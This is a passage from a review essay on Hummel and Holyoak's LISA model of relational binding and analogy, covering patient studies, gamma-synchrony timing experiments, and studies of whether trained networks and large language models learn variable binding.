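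They argue that a cat can manage with one-role predicates such as *can-walk-on (x)*, where only the surface varies because the walker is always the cat. But whether one object will fit inside another depends on two things that can both vary. Multi-place predicates also allow one proposition to fill a role in another, which makes the number of possible expressions unlimited. Without this, *n* elements allow at most 2ⁿ groupings.

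The change also affects the identity function. LISA solves it with mapping and one-place predicates, so Hummel and Heaton group it with the termite task. The main demonstration in the 2000 chapter therefore does not require everything they now count as symbolic thought. This grouping fits the animal evidence better, since monkeys and chimpanzees can learn to pick the object identical to a sample and then do the same with new objects.

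The simulations show that, within LISA, the full set of mechanisms is enough for these tasks and neither added ability can replace the other. They are much weaker evidence about what minds in general require. Hummel and Heaton coded the features by hand, and in the last three tasks they chose features that would lead a model without the relevant ability to the wrong answer. This was a reasonable way to rule out solutions based on features alone, but much of the pattern in the table therefore follows from the design. All four architectures also had dynamic binding, so the simulations did not test whether it is necessary.

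Hummel and Heaton modeled the extra version of the toy task on Balint's syndrome, in which damage to both parietal lobes leaves a person unable to perceive more than one object at a time. They predict that these patients will be unable to judge whether one unfamiliar object can go on top of another. The same prediction follows from most theories, because the patients cannot see both objects at once, so a positive result would do little to support LISA in particular.

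### Patients with brain damage

LISA has also reproduced patterns in human errors. In *A Neurocomputational Model of Analogical Reasoning and its Breakdown*, Morrison, Krawczyk and colleagues (2004) tested people with frontotemporal lobar degeneration, a form of dementia. Some had damage mainly in the frontal lobes and others mainly in the front part of the temporal lobes.

The first experiment compared seven frontal patients, six temporal patients and eight healthy people of similar age and education. Each participant saw ten pairs of pictures. In one pair, the first picture showed a man restraining a dog, and the second showed a tree restraining a dog, with a boy also in the picture. When asked what went with the man, participants could choose the boy, who looked like him, or the tree, which played the same role. Both patient groups chose the role match less often than the healthy participants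 did.

The second experiment used 24 word problems, such as "play is to game as give is to party or take". "Party" is correct, but "take" has the stronger association with "give". The seven frontal patients and the five temporal patients, as groups, both made more errors than the ten healthy people. The frontal patients had particular trouble when the wrong word had the stronger association (p = .04), while the temporal patients did badly on all types of problem.

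Morrison and colleagues then imitated frontal damage in LISA by cutting the learning rate for mapping connections from 0.9 to 0.4 and reducing inhibition between competing units in memory from 1.0 to 0.4. Neither change was enough on its own. They imitated temporal damage by raising the share of lost connections to semantic features from 10% to 75%. The damaged models reproduced the main patterns in the patients' errors.

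This supports the idea that analogy depends on rapid learning, inhibition and knowledge of what relations mean. It doesn't test binding by synchrony, because the researchers left that mechanism intact. The groups were small, and the researchers could adjust the amount of damage in the model. A later network, which learned relations between words without any mechanism built specifically for analogy, also reproduced the general decline after temporal damage.

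Morrison and colleagues cite two earlier findings that bear more directly on how many relations a person can handle. In one, frontal patients did about as well as others on visual puzzles that involved at most one relation, but much worse when they had to combine two. In the other, healthy people chose fewer matches by role in the picture test when a second task loaded their working memory. Krawczyk (2008) likewise attributes frontal patients' reasoning problems to both difficulty combining relations and poor control of interference. LISA predicts such a limit, but so would a model that stored bindings in a few memory slots.

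### Does timing do the binding?

Lu, Morrison and colleagues (2006), including Hummel and Holyoak, tested timing more directly in *Role of Gamma-Band Synchronization in Priming of Form Discrimination for Multiobject Displays*. Participants judged the relation between two rectangles suggested only by their corners. Before each display, crosses flickered on a grid for 1.2 seconds at 60 frames a second. In the synchronous condition, the corners of both rectangles appeared in the same frame. In the asynchronous condition, each rectangle's corners appeared in a separate frame. In the random condition, the crosses marked neither rectangle.

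A group of 11 observers could not reliably detect rectangles in the flicker at this speed. The synchronous flicker looked more like the display that followed, but Hummel's model of shape recognition predicts that it should be the less helpful of the two, because firing all the corners together should merge the rectangles into one object.

The main experiments supported Hummel's prediction. When 27 people had to respond if the rectangles had different orientations, their average times were 809 milliseconds after asynchronous flicker, 819 after synchronous and 823 after random. Responses were reliably faster after asynchronous flicker than after either of the others. In a second task, 24 people judged whether the rectangles were one above the other or side by side, and the averages for the same three conditions were 664, 672 and 673 milliseconds. In this task, the difference between asynchronous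 and synchronous flicker fell just short of significance (p = .06).

This is the best evidence of the three that timing plays a role, but the effects were only 9 to 14 milliseconds relative to random flicker, and they depended on the task. In preliminary studies, synchronous flicker helped people judge that two rectangles had the same orientation. Lu and colleagues suggest that two matching rectangles together produce a strong signal for their shared orientation, and they chose the later tasks to prevent people from using that signal. The experiments measured reaction times, not neural firing, and tested how people group corners into shapes rather than how they bind fillers to roles.

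Lu and colleagues noted in 2006 that gamma-band activity, brain rhythms of roughly 30 to 80 cycles a second, was well established, but that its role in visual binding was controversial. Neuroscientists have still not settled that role. Neurons can fire in step because they receive the same input or belong to the same circuit, even if no later neurons use the timing to tell what goes with what. A direct test of Hummel's theory would record from a person's neurons as they think first that John loves Mary and then that Mary loves John, to see whether the same neurons fire with only their timing changed. The recordings that Hummel and Heaton cite come from other animals.

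## Tests of trained neural networks

In the 2000 chapter, Holyoak and Hummel predicted that a network that learns from examples but cannot bind values to variables would never achieve universal generalization, the ability to apply a learned rule to any input, including inputs unlike all earlier examples. They expected more training to make no difference, even after millions of passes through the examples.

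The claim that a model cannot generalize universally without binding does not imply that networks trained by back-propagation cannot learn to bind. The chapter treats these networks as its standard example of models without variables, but it doesn't show that training could never produce variables. A footnote attributes the failure to missing role-filler representations, not to back-propagation itself, and adds that a model without them would fail even if the modeler set its weights by hand.

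A trained network that generalized universally without bindings would refute the conditional claim, whereas one that did so because it had learned to bind would refute only the further claim. Researchers therefore have to examine a network's internal workings as well as score its answers. Otherwise, a defender of the conditional claim could credit any successful network with binding, and no result could refute the claim.

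### The early evidence

The chapter's main example of failure is the Story Gestalt, a network that St. John trained in 1992 on 1,000,000 short texts built from 136 concepts. In some texts, a person decided to go somewhere and then drove there, as when John drove a jeep to the restaurant or Harry drove a Mercedes to the beach. When George decided to go to the airport in a new text, the network typically had him go to the restaurant or the beach instead. St. John noted that role binding had been difficult for the model.

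Marcus gave a general reason to expect such failures. Training does not usefully adjust the connections of a unit that was never active, so the network's response to that unit depends on the connections' initial random weights. A network that has learned to answer "1" with "1" and "2" with "2" as separate associations has learned nothing about an item represented by its own untrained unit.

This argument is sound, but it depends on how the network represents the new item. If "4" is a new pattern over units already used in training, the network may get it right. The dispute is then whether this counts as going beyond the training examples.

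### Two studies from 2019

In *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models* (2019), Puebla, Martin and Doumas (Hummel's earlier collaborator on DORA) rebuilt the Story Gestalt and tested it alongside a newer network, a sequence-to-sequence model with attention. The newer network takes in a story and produces an answer one word at a time. Its attention mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the story relevant to the next word of the answer.

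The researchers trained the Story Gestalt on 1,000,000 stories and the newer network on 500,000. Each question named one event, such as "tipped", and the network had to produce the whole event, such as "Anne tipped waiter big". An answer counted as correct only if every filler was right.

Three tests changed the statistics of the stories. In one, Lois and Albert went to a restaurant, although neither had done so in training. In another, an expensive restaurant was nearby, although in training expensive restaurants had always been far away. In the third, the events came in random order. Each story still contained the answer, so a network that bound fillers to roles could answer by copying it.

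The Story Gestalt almost always replaced Lois and Albert with people who often went to restaurants in the training stories. Its input had a separate unit for each combination of concept and role, which is the kind of conjunctive code Hummel criticizes. The newer network handled Lois and Albert slightly better than it handled ordinary stories. Its codes for words came from a large body of text in which names occur in similar contexts, so its code for Lois already resembled its codes for the people who went to restaurants in the training stories. But the newer network did worse than the Story Gestalt on the other two tests. Puebla and colleagues concluded that neither network could dynamically bind independent roles and fillers.

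Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge*, replied by testing four recurrent networks, which process a story one word at a time and carry an internal state forward. This state was the only memory in two of them, a simple recurrent network and an LSTM, which has gates that control what it keeps. The Fast Weights network also had connections that changed quickly during a story, and a reduced Neural Turing Machine could write to and read from 128 memory slots. The stories were about a coffee shop with poetry readings, and the networks had to identify the filler of one role, such as the poet. Each word was encoded as a random list of 50 numbers, so the code contained no information about the word's meaning.

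When training included only six fillers for each role, all four networks scored 0% on fillers they had not seen, because they always answered with a filler from training. The researchers then gave every filler a new random code in every story. The two networks with separate memories learned to answer all six kinds of question. The LSTM could identify only the main customer, who always appeared at the same place in the story, and the simple network could not answer any of the questions.

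| Test | Puebla and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New stories like those in training | Both networks did well | All four scored above chance |
| Familiar filler in a script or role where it never appeared in training | Story Gestalt failed; the newer network passed | Both networks with separate memories scored 100%; the others scored above chance |
| Fillers never seen in training | Not tested | 0% after training on few fillers; both networks with separate memories succeeded after training on constantly new ones |
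| Reversal of a perfect regularity | Both did poorly | Not tested |
| Events in a different order | Both did worse | None succeeded consistently |

Part of the difference came from the training, since the same networks went from complete failure to success when the fillers stopped repeating. With a few familiar fillers, a network can do well by learning which words tend to go with which roles, but that strategy fails when every story has new fillers. Chen and colleagues also credit the separate memories, which neither of the earlier networks had.

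The tests also differed in difficulty. Puebla and colleagues reversed a regularity that had held in every relevant training story. Chen and colleagues excluded each filler from only one of the four roles during training, then tested it in that role. Their score of 100% therefore doesn't show that their networks would have handled the nearby expensive restaurant in Puebla and colleagues' test.

The Neural Turing Machine tended to store the filler of each role in particular slots, and to read from those slots when queried about that role. The slot identified the role, so the network did not need to change the filler's code. This resembles binding by position in written notation. The researchers could recover the fillers from the memory, but they fitted a separate decoder for each role, so they did not establish that a filler had the same code in every role.

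Hummel's objection to O'Reilly and Busby applies here too, because the new fillers were new combinations of 50 numbers, and training had used all 50. But a name a person hears for the first time also consists of familiar sounds, so a test that rules out all familiar components might also rule out most human generalization.

### Binding inside transformers

Large language models are transformers, which have a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and update these vectors through a series of layers. Components called attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and what they copy depends on how well the vectors at the two positions match. A transformer can therefore form a temporary binding without changing its weights. To test whether it does, researchers record some of its activity on one text, insert it while the model processes another, and check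 whether the answer changes as predicted.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on programs of 17 lines. One line might set b to 8, another q to b and another z to q, and the network would have to give the value of z when the last line named it. Early in training the network produced digits roughly at random and was right about 12% of the time. It then reached 56% by favoring numbers from the first two lines. Finally it learned to follow chains of up to four steps and was right more than 99.9% of the time, although it still used a shortcut when the answer was on the first line.

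Wu and colleagues found 10 components of the network's activity that carried the number and 26 that carried the name of the variable. Swapping only the number components between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name components did so in 87%. The binding is dynamic, and it is close to independent because the number can change while the name stays the same. In effect, the transformer combines a name and a number at one position in the text, much as LISA combines a role and a filler at one moment in time. But the test programs used the same letters and digits as the training programs, so the network never had to handle new symbols in these tests.

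In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for variables in Llama3-70B, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it two examples of a pattern made from arbitrary tokens and asked it to complete a third. In an ABA pattern the last token repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. The model completed 95% of the patterns correctly. Marcus had used patterns like these with seven-month-old infants to argue that people have mechanisms for processing symbols.

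Heads in the early layers marked tokens as A or B according to which other tokens they matched. Heads in the middle layers predicted which variable came next, and later heads retrieved the token that filled it. The researchers made pairs of texts in which the same token was A in one and B in the other. When they copied the output of the early or middle heads from one text to the other, the model shifted toward the answer for the other pattern. Disabling the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Disabling less important heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost all of them were disabled.

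The codes for A and B were mostly the same whatever token filled them, but they retained some information about the token, so the binding is only partly independent by Hummel's definition. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the subject matter of a problem affects how well language models reason. They note that subject matter also affects how well people reason, as in Wason's selection task. If the variables in human thought also retain traces of their fillers, a model of human thought should not be required to keep the two strictly independent.

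Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied how Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B represent texts that give several facts about each person. In a text about where Sean and Jose were born and where they live now, the activity for "Berlin" encodes that the city belongs to the second person and the second relation. The person and the relation are encoded along separate directions, so the facts form a grid. Shifting the activity by one step along either direction made the answer from the neighboring cell more likely, while disturbing it along random directions had little effect.

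Each cell of the grid stands for a combination, as in a conjunctive code, but the person and the relation can vary separately. In this respect the code is closer to addition than to a tensor product. It still depends somewhat on the subject matter, since a decoder fitted to texts about one subject often worked less well on another until the researchers corrected for the average difference in activity. Stereotypes had little effect on the bindings. In texts about people such as a nurse and a CEO, a decoder used the activity for "female" to identify which person was a woman. It was right 95% of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94% when it did not.

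Binding becomes less orderly as the number of facts grows. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on lists of linked items, such as Ann and ale or Tim and tea. They copied activity from the last token of one question to the last token of another, and arranged the lists so that different methods of retrieval would give different answers. If the first question was about Ann, second in her list, the model might name the second drink in the new list, Ann's drink in the new list, or the answer to the first question.

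Near the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups of three items each, the models relied mainly on position. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of one small model's answers, and the other two methods mattered more. A combination of all three methods predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. Position is a tag much like the one Hummel wants, because it does not depend on what the group contains. Retrieving the answer through Ann is more like using an association between two particular items. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that people also show a bias toward the beginning and end of a list. But a person would struggle to keep 20 new groups in mind at once, and LISA can hold only a few bindings at a time.

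### What makes a network learn to bind?

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the ABA and ABB patterns. They averaged a network's activity at the last token over many ABA examples, and separately over many ABB examples. They then gave the network a new text, subtracted one average from its activity and added the other. If the network switched to the answer for the other pattern, it had a code for the role that worked across different fillers.

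The results depended heavily on the variety of the training data. The change almost never worked after training on 200 examples, but it worked every time after 100,000 or more. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it worked 5% of the time when the network had learned two rules and 95% when it had learned ten. Networks trained on data in which each token was always A or always B did nearly perfectly on similar texts, but the change hardly ever worked in these networks. When the researchers reversed the tokens' roles, networks with a small vocabulary failed, while those with a large one still succeeded. These results support the view that differences in training explain much of the contrast between the two studies from 2019.

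A plain feed-forward network with no attention also learned the task, and the change worked every time in all five of its training runs. The 2000 chapter described this kind of network as unable to represent variables. This is good evidence against the further claim that back-propagation cannot produce binding. Li and Webb also found that both this network and a transformer learned to link names to attributes in texts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall".

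The experiment has limits as a test of Hummel's case. Every text had five tokens in fixed places, much like the one role that the LSTM had handled in 2019, so the plain network's success doesn't show that attention or a separate memory is unnecessary when the places vary. Nobody yet knows how the plain network implements the code. All the test tokens came from the training vocabulary, so the results don't refute Marcus's argument about untrained units.

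The conditional claim is also consistent with these tests, because the networks that generalized well and that researchers examined closely had something like bindings inside them. Yang and colleagues say their results may vindicate the older view that human-like reasoning requires some form of symbol processing, whether innate or learned.

### Hummel and Holyoak on current AI

Hummel and Heaton acknowledge that the success of transformers seems to call all their claims into question. They suggest that language models might solve analogies using only the statistics of their enormous training text. They also accept that attention may resemble dynamic binding or substitute for it. But they argue that attention is not fully flexible, because how it works depends on the model's training data.

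As an illustration, Hummel and Heaton asked three image generators from OpenAI and Google for a tent on the wing of a plane parked on the wing of a seagull. The systems merged the plane with the bird, put objects in the wrong places or duplicated parts. Hummel and Heaton expect developers to fix particular errors like these by adding examples to the training data, but think errors of the same kind will persist.

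This is weak evidence about binding in language models. Producing an image involves more than representing who is on whose wing, and Hummel and Heaton did not ask people to draw the scene for comparison. Their statement that transformers do not represent roles independently of fillers is too strong, given the experiments on Llama and the small transformers. Their prediction would be easier to test if they specified in advance which unusual combinations should cause errors.

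Their argument about the amount of training is stronger. A person would need thousands of years to read the text used to train a large language model, yet children can hold a conversation by about age three and learn words from two or three examples. LISA needed only one remembered example in these simulations, though the researchers supplied its concepts. Li and Webb's results fit this argument, since their networks developed independent codes only after varied training, often on millions of texts.

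A trained language model can also pick up a new pattern from two examples, as Llama3-70B did. It had vast earlier training, but adults also bring years of experience to such tasks, as Holyoak and Hummel noted when defending LISA. The comparison with children is therefore more informative than comparing how many examples each system needs for a single new task.

In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that language models did well on analogy problems, in some cases rivaling people. Other researchers questioned how robust this ability was, and the study did not establish how the models solved the problems. Webb later worked on the Llama3-70B study and the experiments with small networks, which suggest a mechanism for simple patterns. They do not show that it also handles analogies between whole stories, which require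 matching many relations at once.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can now solve major mathematical problems. Such a system must somehow keep track of what its variables stand for, but its proofs do not show whether its bindings are independent or whether it reasons as people do.
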